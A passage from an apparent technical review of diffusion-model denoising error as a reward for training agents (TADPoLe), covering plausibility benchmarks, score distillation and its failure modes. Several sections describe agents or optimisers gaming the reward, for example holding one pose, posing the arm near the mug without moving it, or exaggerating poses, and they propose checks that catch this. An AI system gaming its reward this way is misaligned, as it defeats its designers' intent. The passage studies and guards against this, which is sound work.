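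The two versions differ in both size and word order, so we can't tell from the drop alone which matters. The heatmaps suggest that size does, since the largest object's share of the error was nearly the same whether the caption named it first or last. When the false caption changed a small object, the network's error rose there, but the large unchanged object still contributed more error overall. A classifier that adds up squared errors weights each part of the picture in proportion to its area.

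Backgrounds usually cover the largest area. Fathi and colleagues used 20 categories of ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds and measured the following accuracies, in percent:

| Background | SD 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Redrawn from the category name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Changed to a conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Changed to a conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
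| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

A conflicting background lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 6 to 7. Removing the background also lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy, which suggests that it had been using the scenery to identify the object. However, a cut-out object on a blank page is an unusual image, so the domain gap may explain part of that drop. The heatmaps showed more error on the background than on the object at every noise level, but a background can have more error just because it is larger, so the drops in accuracy are stronger evidence.

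Stable Diffusion 3 has a different architecture and training objective but showed the same weaknesses. It scored 48.2% in the hard size test, against 75.6% in the easy one, and 26.7% with conflicting textures, against 42.1% with the original background.

### What this could mean for a reward

None of these experiments trained an agent, so their consequences for rewards are inferences. The most direct inference is that a TADPoLe reward for a prompt about arrangement, such as putting a mug to the left of a coffee machine, may depend mostly on whether both objects are visible. When pictures changed style, Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still recognise pairs of objects but not their positions, and simulator frames look unlike most photographs. The mug and the machine are both visible from the first frame, so such a reward would give the agent little to learn from.

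These tests mostly use the conditional error, while TADPoLe gives more weight to the alignment term. Kong and colleagues' result for that term on captions about relations is more encouraging. However, the false captions in that test come from swapping words, which can produce sentences like "the shirt is wearing the man". Many of these could be rejected because they are odd, whatever the picture shows. A reward can't distinguish "left" from "right" this way, because both are equally normal.

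Small changes across the background can outweigh a small object's effect on the reconstruction term. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 frame has 4,096 cells, and a mug that fills 2% of the frame covers about 82 of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that placing the mug correctly improves the term by 0.05 in each of those cells, for a total of 4.1. A change of 0.002 in each of the other cells would total 8.0, nearly twice as much. Subtracting the unconditional error doesn't remove the prompt's effect on the table, the wall or the robot.

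A fixed background harms a reward less than the classification results suggest. If the wall looks the same in every frame, it adds some random variation, but on average it adds about the same amount to every score and doesn't change which frames score higher. The parts of the scene that the agent can change are a greater concern. A robot arm usually fills more of the frame than the mug it is supposed to move, so posing the arm to suit the prompt could earn a higher reward than moving the mug. Placing the camera closer to the object, or adding up the error only in the cells around it, should help.

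Comparing mirrored frames takes little compute and can show, before any training, whether the reward distinguishes left from right. Flipping a rendered scene swaps left and right but keeps the size of every object and the amount of background the same. A researcher could average the reward over many noise samples for both versions of the frame. If the version with the mug on the left doesn't score higher under a prompt that places it there, training on that reward can't teach an agent which side to choose.

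## Tests on video: motion and physical plausibility

A drawer passes through the same positions whether a robot opens it or closes it, so an image model's total score can't distinguish the two. It also misses differences in speed, since a slow walk and a fast one can consist of the same poses. A video model might do better because it denoises several frames together.

Vélez, Polanía and colleagues (2025), in *From Image to Video*, trained the same architecture to generate images and, separately, videos, then compared how useful the two networks' internal features were for other tasks. The video network did better on all of them, including action recognition, though by widely varying margins. Its features evidently contain more information about motion. But TADPoLe's reward uses only the noise prediction, so this information can help only if it affects that prediction.

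### Possible and impossible events

In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested whether video models have a lower denoising error on physically possible events than on impossible ones. They rendered pairs of possible and impossible videos in the 3D program Blender, keeping the camera, lighting, textures and starting shapes the same within each pair. In one scenario, a ball drops and bounces. In the impossible versions, it bounces too high, sinks through the floor, changes size in mid-air or jumps to another height. Five of the twelve scenarios involve rigid objects, two involve cloth, three involve liquids and two involve shadows. Each scenario has ten variations.

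For each video, the method averages the squared error over ten evenly spaced noise levels. Both videos in a pair get the same noise and the same prompt, such as "a pendulum swinging". If $L(x^+)$ is the average error on the possible video and $L(x^-)$ the error on the impossible one, the model gets the pair wrong when

$$L(x^+) \ge L(x^-).$$

The table gives the percentage of wrong pairs for seven of the twelve text-to-video models. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

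| Model | Average of 12 scenarios | Pendulum | Falling droplet | Waving cloth | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 78.6 | 44.0 |
| ModelScope | 52.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 84.3 | 40.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8 | 65.0 | 53.3 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 48.2 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| Wan2.1, 1.3B | 48.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 78.0 |
| Wan2.1, 14B | 43.8 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 34.3 | 64.0 |
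| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 77.1 | 68.0 |

AnimateDiff, the model in Video-TADPoLe, did worst of all twelve. Hunyuan did best and still got more than two pairs in five wrong.

Error rates near 80% can't come from guessing. On waving cloth, most of these models had lower denoising error on the impossible video, perhaps because in some versions part of the cloth suddenly freezes, and a still cloth is simpler than a rippling one. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that impossible events are sometimes visually simpler. Krojer and colleagues had the same problem with photographs, where comparing raw errors selected the easier picture whatever the caption.

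Averaged over all twelve models, the published error rates are about 42% for shadows, 48% for liquids, 52% for rigid objects and 56% for cloth. Yuan and colleagues describe liquids as the hardest domain, which these averages don't support.

Larger models tended to do better, as the two sizes of Wan2.1 show, but CogVideoX-5B did slightly worse than the smaller CogVideoX model. In a separate experiment with five models, the error rate usually fell as the number of frames rose from 8 to 64. Video-TADPoLe uses windows of up to eight frames, which is at the short end of that range.

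The rankings are less stable than they look from the averages. The percentages are consistent with only 50 to 90 comparisons per scenario, so chance could move a single figure by ten points. Yuan and colleagues also ran nine of the models on IntPhys, an older collection of possible and impossible videos about whether objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. Hunyuan again did best, with 30.5% wrong, but AnimateDiff came third with 43.9% and the large Wan2.1 model came second to last with 50.8%.

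For the human comparison, each model generated 120 videos of the twelve scenarios, and people rated their physical consistency from 1 to 5. Yuan and colleagues compared the ranking of models by these ratings with the ranking by denoising error. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.44, meaning the two rankings agreed on roughly 72% of pairs of models. The best of three automatic video judges reached 0.39. The result supports using denoising error to compare generators, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the error on a particular video, which a reward requires.

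### What matching the appearance changes

Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, used a generator's own prediction error to judge the physical plausibility of individual videos. They paired 45 real videos with generated ones that showed a similar scene but a clear physical failure. The error was lower on the real video in 37 pairs (82%).

That is far better than any model's average in LikePhys. Part of the difference may come from the newer generator and from a mask that concentrates the score on moving areas. But real and generated footage can also differ in texture, sharpness and camera noise, even in pairs chosen to look alike. In LikePhys the same renderer produces both videos, so a model can't use such differences to tell them apart.

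People also tended to agree with the Proprio score when comparing two generated videos made from the same prompt or starting image, choosing the low-error video as more plausible than the high-error one in 67% of comparisons. The mask itself seems useful. When Hassan and colleagues selected one of 16 videos from Wan2.2 5B, 58.1% of random picks passed a benchmark's test of physical common sense, compared with 64.8% of picks using the ordinary error and 68.2% using the masked error. A reward could use a similar mask to reduce the influence of a large, static background.

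### Plausible is not the same as requested

LikePhys uses the same prompt for both videos in each pair, and the prompt always describes the possible event. The test therefore measures plausibility rather than agreement with the prompt. Eight wordings of the prompt, tried on four scenarios, made no significant difference to the error rate, and changing the strength of classifier-free guidance made little difference.

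This matters for TADPoLe because its reconstruction term subtracts the conditional error from the unconditional error. Let $g_c$ be the amount by which the impossible video's conditional error exceeds the possible one's, and let $g_u$ be the same gap without a prompt. The difference between the two reconstruction terms is then

$$r^{\text{rec}}(x^+) - r^{\text{rec}}(x^-) = g_c - g_u.$$

If natural motion makes a video easier to denoise by the same amount with and without the prompt, it does not raise TADPoLe's reward. Yuan and colleagues didn't run their test without a prompt, but the small effects of wording and guidance suggest that the two amounts are similar. If so, a better physics score would not make TADPoLe's reward much better at recognising natural motion.

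The simulator also enforces its own physics, so an agent can't make a ball teleport or a shadow vanish. The reward needs to distinguish walking from other physically possible movements, such as lurching or crawling.

Rewarding low raw error instead could lead the agent to neglect the task. When Hassan and colleagues used the unmasked error to choose among Hunyuan's videos, the share with good physical common sense rose from 75.0% to 77.2%, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 61.1% to 56.7%. They explain that simplifying the action in the prompt can make a video less likely to contain physical errors. The simplest plausible video of a humanoid might show it standing still.

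### Information that the error does not show

A video network may contain more information about physics than its error shows. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of video models to label single videos as plausible or implausible. With the 1.3B version of Wan, the classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on IntPhys and a similar benchmark. The same kind of classifier reached only 50% when trained on the compressed video that the network receives as input. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) also reports that a linear classifier can detect plausibility from intermediate features, most clearly in the middle layers and under substantial noise.

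It is less clear whether the denoising network creates this information. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) found that linear classifiers miss physical plausibility in Wan 2.1's compressed video but can detect it after one fixed nonlinear step. Either way, the classifier needs training on labelled examples. TADPoLe has no such classifier, and a squared error adds the relevant differences to many irrelevant ones.

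Video generators show little sign of a strong bias towards physically possible events. In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) averaged the compressed versions of a possible and an impossible video, added noise and had six generators denoise the blend without a prompt. During denoising, a guidance step pulled each result towards whichever original it resembled more. People judged 61% to 70% of the results impossible when denoising started from equal parts video and noise, and 47% to 52% when it started from pure noise, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two originals at random.

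### Opening versus closing

No published test appears to measure whether a text-to-video model's denoising error separates actions that differ only in direction or order. LikePhys comes closest, since it includes videos made impossible by putting their frames out of order. Error rates on these videos varied more between models than for any other kind of violation. But scrambling creates sudden jumps that are absent when a video of a drawer opening is played backwards, so a network could detect scrambled frames without any information about which direction is correct.

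Suitable videos already exist. *Chirality in Action* (2025) collects everyday actions with natural opposites, such as opening and closing a door or folding and unfolding a cloth. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) describes the Reversed in Time benchmark, where a clip of a woman opening a laptop, played backwards, gets the caption "a woman closing a laptop". Researchers have used both to test the features of video models or systems that match videos to text, but not to test denoising error. In *Chirality in Action*, averaging a video's features over time worked noticeably worse than keeping their order. TADPoLe's return also sums scores over time, so any information about order has to come from within a window.

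A test for rewards could use the same clips. Let $x$ be a video of a drawer opening, $\bar{x}$ the same video reversed, and $R(x, y)$ the average reconstruction term under prompt $y$. The reward handles direction correctly if

$$R(x, \text{“opening”}) > R(\bar{x}, \text{“opening”}) \quad \text{and} \quad R(\bar{x}, \text{“closing”}) > R(x, \text{“closing”}).$$

An image model can't pass this test. A video model that scores forward footage higher regardless of the prompt fails the second condition. Random scores would pass a quarter of the time.

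The test should use the same window length as the reward. If a drawer takes 100 frames to open, a window of eight frames covers about 7% of the movement. The heavy noise in Video-TADPoLe may hide such a small change, even if the model could distinguish opening from closing over the whole clip.

### Checking a reward before training

The best noise level is hard to know in advance. In LikePhys, the level that best separated possible from impossible videos depended on the model and the scenario. Hassan and colleagues got better results from middle levels than from a wider range. The policy-discrimination test from Luo and colleagues can be used to choose the noise level, window length and stride before training.

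The test keeps combinations of settings that give a good recording a higher reward than a bad one. Users can also include recordings of intermediate quality.

Luo and colleagues adapted AnimateDiff to the simulator in several ways, and the noise level they chose for walking varied with the adapted version. For one version they chose level 500 for the humanoid and 600 for the dog, and for another they chose 600 for the humanoid and 500 for the dog. They don't report how far apart the rewards of the good and bad recordings were, or how many combinations passed.

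Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn. With settings chosen this way, one adapted version trained a humanoid to a walking return of only 1.8, while the unadapted AnimateDiff reached 145.8. Two recordings are also very weak evidence. Suppose a user tries three window lengths, three strides and five noise levels, or 45 combinations. A reward with no relation to the task would still rank two recordings correctly in about 22 of them. With five good and five bad recordings, and the requirement that every good one beats every bad one, a random ranking passes with probability

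$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{252},$$

so on average only about 0.2 of the 45 combinations would pass by luck.

This larger check still takes fairly little compute. Scoring ten 300-frame recordings under 45 combinations of settings takes 135,000 frame scores, about 7% of the two million steps in one humanoid training run. The user can then test the chosen settings on recordings not used to choose them.

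The bad recordings should include failures that look almost right. For "a robot arm opening a drawer", these could be an arm resting beside an open drawer, an arm touching a closed one, and the expert recording played backwards. If the only bad example is an arm waving in empty space, a reward that merely detects an arm near a drawer will pass the test. Scoring the expert recording under a wrong prompt, such as "a robot arm closing a drawer", shows whether the verb affects the reward.

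Good recordings are harder to get, but in a simulator a user can often pose a figure kneeling by setting its joints by hand, or move a drawer along a scripted path. An agent trained on a related task with a ground-truth reward can supply others, since the chosen settings can carry over to new prompts. Once training starts, the user can save recordings at regular intervals and rank them by eye. If the reward keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse, the agent has found a weakness in the reward that the original recordings didn't cover.

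## Optimising images and 3D objects against a diffusion model

A score that picks the right image from a fixed set can still fail when an optimiser changes images to raise the score. Most evidence on this comes from text-to-3D generation, where score distillation sampling (SDS) adjusts an object for thousands of steps so that its rendered views fit a prompt.

Poole and colleagues, who introduced SDS, also showed how misleading a score can become under optimisation. For comparison, they optimised 3D objects against CLIP, using 153 captions. The CLIP network used as the objective then matched 99.9% of the objects to the right caption, compared with 79.1% of real photographs with those captions. When the researchers rendered the objects without colour to show only their shapes, other CLIP networks were right about 1% of the time, which is close to guessing. Nearly everything recognisable about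 the objects was in their surface colours. Objects made with SDS reached 58.5% in the same test.

### From denoising error to score distillation

Let $\theta$ be the numbers that describe a 3D object and $g$ the renderer, so that $x = g(\theta)$ is one view of the object. The obvious approach is to adjust $\theta$ until the views have a low conditional error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\, \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon \rVert^2 \,\right],$$

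where $w(t)$ sets the weight of each noise level. By the chain rule, and with constant factors absorbed into $w(t)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\, \underbrace{(\epsilon_c - \epsilon)}_{\text{noise residual}}\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \epsilon_c}{\partial x_t}}_{\text{network Jacobian}}\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{renderer Jacobian}} \right].$$

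The network Jacobian records how much each number in the prediction changes when each number in the noisy image changes.

Minimising this loss did not produce realistic images, even when Poole and colleagues directly adjusted the pixels of a single image instead of a 3D object. Alexandros Graikos and colleagues had made the approach work with a carefully chosen sequence of noise levels, but Poole and colleagues found it brittle and hard to tune.

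They traced part of the difficulty to the network Jacobian. Computing it requires backpropagation through the whole diffusion model, which is expensive. It is also badly conditioned at light noise, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others. They therefore left it out:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right].$$

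Each step renders the object from a random camera, adds noise to the image, runs the frozen network once to predict that noise, and subtracts the true noise from the prediction. The difference determines how to change the pixels, and the renderer's derivatives convert that into a change to the object. One object takes 15,000 steps, which take about an hour and a half on a machine with four of Google's TPU chips.

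SDS omits the network's Jacobian, but Poole and colleagues show that its update still follows the gradient of a loss. That loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between noisy versions of the rendering and the noisy images that the model associates with the prompt. In *Score Jacobian Chaining*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2022) derived almost the same update differently. They assumed that a 3D object is as probable as its views are on average, and applied the chain rule to the gradient of log-probability that a diffusion model supplies. This derivation does not differentiate the network, so the network's Jacobian never appears.

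For an ideal denoiser, one can work out exactly what the omission changes. Let $D_t(x)$ be the divergence at noise level $t$. As the section on theory noted, the error at one noise level is the slope of such a quantity along the noise scale, so

$$D_t(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_t} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon \rVert^2\right] d\lambda,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ stands for pure noise. An SDS step at level 500 lowers the sum of the errors from level 500 up to pure noise, while a step on the plain loss lowers only the error at level 500 itself. Averaged over all levels, SDS is then the plain loss with extra weight on heavy noise. So the plain loss isn't doomed in principle. Its failure must come from the weighting, from the network's imperfections or from the difficulty of following the gradient, which fits the success of the Graikos team with well-chosen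 noise levels.

### Why reinforcement learning climbs the full score

SDS needs a renderer that it can differentiate. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a black box that takes in a frame and returns a number. In one standard form, the gradient for a policy $\pi_\phi$ is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\tau) \right],$$

where $R$ is the return of an episode $\tau$. The formula contains no derivative of the diffusion model or the simulator. TD-MPC, the algorithm behind TADPoLe's results, works differently but also learns only from the reward values.

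The agent learns by trial and error, so its estimate of the reward's gradient includes the effect of the network Jacobian, even though nobody computes the Jacobian. If a small change of pose shifts the network's prediction in a way that raises the reward, the agent can find that change. An SDS step does not capture the Jacobian's effect because it only moves the image in the direction of the network's current prediction.

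This makes score distillation an imperfect precedent for TADPoLe. Score distillation gets its good results from an update that leaves out part of the slope, and when Poole and colleagues followed the full slope over pixels, the images were poor. But TADPoLe doesn't reward low conditional error, and its agent controls only the joints of one body instead of every pixel. This much smaller search space gives the agent less room to exploit odd features of the network.

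### Guidance alone, and the alignment term

In practice SDS also uses classifier-free guidance, which changes the residual to

$$(\epsilon_c - \epsilon) + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u).$$

Poole and colleagues set $w$ to 100, although they give 5 to 30 as the usual range for generating images. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Score Distillation* that this residual can no longer be derived from the diffusion loss. Its guidance part belongs to a different objective, the log-probability that an implicit classifier assigns to the prompt.

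Yu and colleagues measured the two parts while optimising a 3D object. The first was several times larger, but a guidance weight of 40 was enough to make the second dominate. Without guidance, the optimisation failed. They then kept only the second part, $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$, and called the method classifier score distillation. In a study with 30 participants and 2,289 responses, participants chose its objects 59.4% of the time, DreamFusion's 30.3% and a third method's 10.3%. CLIP matched 81.8% of its objects to the right prompt, against 73.1% of DreamFusion's.

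TADPoLe's alignment term is the squared length of the same difference, but the two methods use the difference in opposite ways, so these results do not directly support the term. Classifier score distillation applies $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$ as a correction to the picture, whereas TADPoLe rewards pictures for which the correction is large. In the earlier example with a standing and a lying figure, the correction moves the lying figure towards standing, while the alignment term is higher for the figure that is still lying down.

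The reconstruction term is more closely related to classifier score distillation than the alignment term is. With an ideal denoiser, its sum over all noise levels gives the log ratio from the section on theory. If the sum covers only the noise heavier than level $t$, it gives the same log ratio for the noisy picture, averaged over noise samples. Classifier score distillation performs gradient ascent on this average at level $t$. The results of Yu and colleagues are therefore good evidence that such a sum can guide an optimiser to recognisable objects. They provide little evidence about the alignment term, whose value on a finished object need not be small, since the optimisation can stop once the corrections average to zero across cameras and noise samples.

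### Blurred shapes and garish colours

With weak guidance, SDS tends to produce blurred results. The two-pose example shows one cause. Let a frame again be a single number, and suppose that +1 and −1 fit the prompt equally well. With an image weight of 0.6 and a noise weight of 0.8, which falls inside TADPoLe's range, the ideal denoiser cannot reliably distinguish the two frames. Its average estimate is closer to zero than the frame is, so repeated SDS steps lead to 0, halfway between the two real frames. At this noise level, the plain error is also lower at 0, where it averages about 0.16, than at +1 or −1, where it averages about 0.35. With an image weight of 0.9, SDS steps instead end near +1 or −1, depending on the start.

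Yeh and colleagues saw this on real images. Optimising under randomly chosen noise levels gave average-looking faces with a model trained on faces, and a blurry, empty image with a model trained on bedrooms. Starting with heavy noise and gradually lowering it produced better and more varied faces.

Strong guidance counteracts the blur. For "a squirrel holding a saxophone", Stable Diffusion gave blurry images at a guidance scale of 3 and crisp ones at 10. Yeh and colleagues suggest that guidance narrows the range of suitable images, so averaging them causes less blur. They concede that none of their optimised images matched those from ordinary sampling.

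Strong guidance causes over-saturation. Suppose one picture in a million fits a prompt about a red object. Fitting pictures have an average redness of 1 and all others an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Without guidance, the most probable fitting picture has a redness of 1. Guidance adds $w$ times the log-probability that the picture fits, which moves the best redness to about 8.5 at $w = 7.5$ and about 16 at $w = 100$. The guidance term alone has no best redness, because more red always makes the fit a little more certain.

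This suggests that classifier score distillation should over-saturate badly, but the published results conflict. Yu and colleagues report realistic colours in 3D but artefacts in 2D images, and suspect that the 3D representation and using many views explain the difference. Wei and colleagues found over-saturation in both 2D and 3D when they used the guidance part alone, and attribute the better 3D results to negative prompts, which describe what the picture should not look like. Yu and colleagues use negative prompts, and show that these can weaken the original prompt, as in one example where clothes that should have been blue came out white.

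Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, took a different approach, variational score distillation. They replace the true noise in the SDS residual with the prediction of a second network:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\left(\epsilon_{\text{pretrained}} - \epsilon_{\text{renders}}\right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right].$$

The second network is a copy of the diffusion model that keeps training on the current renderings. If the object's colours become too strong, this copy learns to produce strong colours while the original doesn't, and the difference between their predictions makes the colours weaker. Wang, Lu and colleagues also optimised plain images, to test the optimisation method without the difficulties of 3D. SDS did badly with both weak and strong guidance, while the new method gave realistic pictures at a guidance scale of 7.5.

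The reason for the improvement is less clear than the formula suggests. For one object and a known camera, the clean rendering is always the same, so a perfectly trained second network could predict the added noise $\epsilon$ exactly, and the method would reduce to SDS. Wei and colleagues found that training the second network for 50 steps per update made the images over-smooth, like those from SDS. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the second network lagging behind the optimisation. With weak guidance, they also saw the method keep changing a dog's colour and the layout of the image during optimisation. Their own version adds a term to the second network's training, and people preferred its overall 3D quality to ProlificDreamer's in 65.5% of comparisons.

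### Little variety, and optima in the wrong place

SDS also produces much the same object from different random starts. The divergence it minimises penalises images to which the model assigns low probability, but does not penalise the omission of other good images. Statisticians call this mode seeking, a mode being a peak of the probability density. Poole and colleagues add that heavy noise may merge separate peaks into one, so that every start leads to the same peak. ProlificDreamer can produce varied results by optimising up to four objects together as samples from a distribution, but most of its experiments optimise only one.

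In *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking*, Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues (2025) show that SDS also often misses the peaks, which would at least be good images. They used two-dimensional points instead of images so that they could compute the ideal denoiser and compare the results with the true distribution. In the table, precision is the share of results that land within the distribution, and recall is the share of the distribution that the results cover.

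| Distribution | Ordinary sampling, precision / recall | SDS, precision / recall | Mean-shift, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Spiral | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.18 |
| Pinwheel | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.01 |

On the fractal and the spiral, SDS put almost all its points where there was no data, in what the researchers call phantom modes. Because the denoiser was ideal, a better network would not have helped. SDS has the same defect in the two-pose example, where the optimum at 0 is not a possible frame.

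Their remedy borrows from mean shift, an older method for finding the peaks of a distribution. It uses the diffusion model to generate a new image $y$ while pulling the generation towards the current image $x$, then moves $x$ towards $y$. The pull strengthens over time, so the moves increasingly follow the density close to $x$. The table shows much better precision, but recall stays low because the method still moves images towards peaks.

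With Stable Diffusion and ten prompts, the new method's images had an FID of 114 relative to ordinarily sampled images, compared with 199 for SDS. The example images use a guidance weight of 7.5, at which SDS is known to produce blurry images, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Thamizharasan and colleagues also needed two workarounds to keep the method stable with a real network.

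### Several faces on one head

A 3D dog made by SDS often has a face on every side. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. In DreamFusion's tests with the prompt "a bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat", the simplest version of the method produced a dog with several heads, even though that version got the highest CLIP score on plain coloured renderings.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, explain this from the objective. For a given object and camera, the noisy renderings form a Gaussian whose spread depends only on the noise level. The part of the divergence that measures their variety is therefore constant, and what remains is

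$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,c,\,\epsilon}\left[\log p(x_t \mid y)\right],$$

averaged over cameras $c$. Every view separately has to become a probable picture for the prompt, and nothing in the objective requires the views to differ. If front views of dogs are the most common, a face raises the score of the back view as well. ProlificDreamer has the same weakness when it optimises a single object.

To address this, DreamFusion adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on the camera's position. This helps only to a limited extent. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RecDreamer*, classified images from diffusion models by viewpoint and found that they are biased towards front views even when the prompt names another side.

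Wang, Xu and colleagues instead reward variety across the views. They pool the renderings from all cameras and add the pool's entropy, which measures how varied it is, to the objective. If every view shows the same face, the entropy is low. They tested this change on 120 prompts, and people judged whether each object was a success. SDS succeeded in 15.0% of cases, ProlificDreamer's method in 19.2% and the entropy method in 55.8%. A full-strength entropy term removed the extra faces but also some surface detail, and about half strength worked best.

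Zheng and colleagues change the target distribution. Let $p(c)$ be the share of images that show viewpoint $c$, and $f(c)$ the share that they should have. The corrected density is

$$\tilde{p}(x) = p(x) \sum_c \frac{f(c)}{p(c)}\, p(c \mid x).$$

If 70% of a model's dog pictures show the front and 10% each show the back, left and right, an even split requires weighting front views by 0.36 and each of the others by 2.5. The method estimates the viewpoint by comparing an image with a few examples supplied by the user. Reweighting can't create a view that the model never generates, but Zheng and colleagues report more consistent objects at similar visual quality.

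### Noisy gradients and unfamiliar renderings

Every SDS step depends on one random noise sample and one noise level. Subtracting $\epsilon$ from the prediction does not change the average step, because the noise averages to zero, but Poole and colleagues found that it reduced the variation between steps and sped up the optimisation. Yeh and colleagues saw little difference from this in 3D. The steps still vary a lot even with the subtraction. Thamizharasan and colleagues found their estimate far more efficient than SDS on the two-dimensional data, although each of their steps calls the network many more times.

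At the start of optimisation, an object also looks unlike anything in the training data. Yeh and colleagues showed the effect using an orange blob on a grey background and a denoiser trained on faces. When they gave the network the clean blob but specified a noise level above zero, it produced sharp artefacts that made the picture less like a face. When they added real noise, the network merged the blob into a face. Adding noise and averaging the predictions over several samples is now standard, and TADPoLe also scores only noised frames. But this doesn't close the domain gap, because a strange picture remains partly visible at moderate noise.

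The 3D object itself provides further ways to raise the score without becoming a better object. Poole and colleagues list several in explaining their safeguards:

- The optimiser can paint a complete picture of a squirrel on a flat surface. Rendering some views in plain white, with shading only, makes this less rewarding.
- It can fill the space right in front of the camera, so they confine the object to a sphere.
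- It can turn surfaces away from the camera to make their shading darker, which requires a separate penalty.

Yeh and colleagues had a similar problem with thin fog that filled the scene and happened to look right from one view, so they added a penalty for non-empty space. People found these problems by looking at the results, because the score had risen despite them.

### Which failures could reach a policy

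Score distillation involves no agent, so its lessons for TADPoLe are inferences. A simulator rules out many of the failures above because it fixes the colours, the lighting and the shape of the body. A humanoid cannot make its skin more saturated, grow a second face or fill the air with fog. It also cannot become a blurred average of two poses. Averaging a picture with the left arm raised and one with the right arm raised gives two faint arms, which no setting of the joints can produce.

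A policy could still learn to exaggerate its poses. In the example of the red object, the optimum is much redder than a typical picture that fits the prompt, because extra redness makes the match more certain. A wider split or a higher kick could also make the match more certain, within the limits of the joints and balance. This would be harmless or even welcome for some prompts, but wrong for "a person bowing slightly".

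The preference for a common viewpoint can also persist in agent training, because an agent can turn around. If most pictures captioned "a dog walking" show the dog from the side, the dog may gain more reward by turning its side to the camera than by improving its gait. A camera that turns with the body would remove this incentive.

The most serious parallel with SDS is that TADPoLe, when it uses an image model, adds up separate scores for the frames of an episode. SDS does this for the views of an object, and each view drifts to the most typical picture. If one moment of a stride looks most like "a person walking", a TADPoLe agent gets the highest return by holding that pose in every frame, provided it can balance in it. This suits kneeling, where the goal is a fixed pose, but for walking it would produce the stationary agents discussed in the section on poses and walking. Video-TADPoLe should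 reduce the problem, but only within its short window.

The entropy remedy is hard to apply to agents. A bonus for variety among the frames of an episode would discourage standing still, but an agent could earn it as easily by flailing as by walking. The correct distribution of viewpoints is known, since an object should look different from each side, but the right mixture of poses depends on the task.

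Loss of variety matters less when training an agent, because one good way to kneel is enough. Random noise in the score matters less than a bias shared by all the noise samples. The phantom modes show that SDS can produce such a bias even with an ideal denoiser. TADPoLe uses a different formula, so its false optima, if it has any, may lie elsewhere.

A researcher could check a trained agent with little effort by adapting the safeguards against painted surfaces. Poole and colleagues found that a wide range of camera positions was critical for coherent objects, but TADPoLe scores a single view. The researcher could render the finished behaviour from several new angles, with plain grey textures, and ask people what the figure is doing. This would make it easy to spot a pose that looks right only from the training camera.

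## What the most likely images look like

A simpler reward than TADPoLe's would depend only on how low the conditional error is. A low error summed over all noise levels goes with a high likelihood, so an agent trained this way would search for the frames that are most probable under the model. Researchers who searched for the most probable images found blurred pictures, cartoons and blank images, even though the model generates good photographs.

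### Why the peak is an unusual place

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. The standard example is a Gaussian in many dimensions. *StressDream* (2026), which is about steering video models to test robot policies, gives its log-density per coordinate as

$$-\frac{1}{D}\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2D}.$$

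The density is highest at the centre, where $x = 0$, but almost no samples fall near it. With $D = 1{,}000$, the squares of a sample's coordinates add up to about 1,000, so the sample lies about 31.6 from the centre. Some 99.7% of samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7, and the region where nearly all samples lie is called the typical set. The density at the centre is $e^{500}$ (about $10^{217}$) times higher than at the usual distance, yet the chance of drawing a sample within half that distance is less than 1 in $10^{138}$, because there is far more volume further out. *SCOPED* (2025), a method for detecting inputs unlike a diffusion model's training data, refers to this concentration of samples around one distance as the Gaussian annulus theorem.

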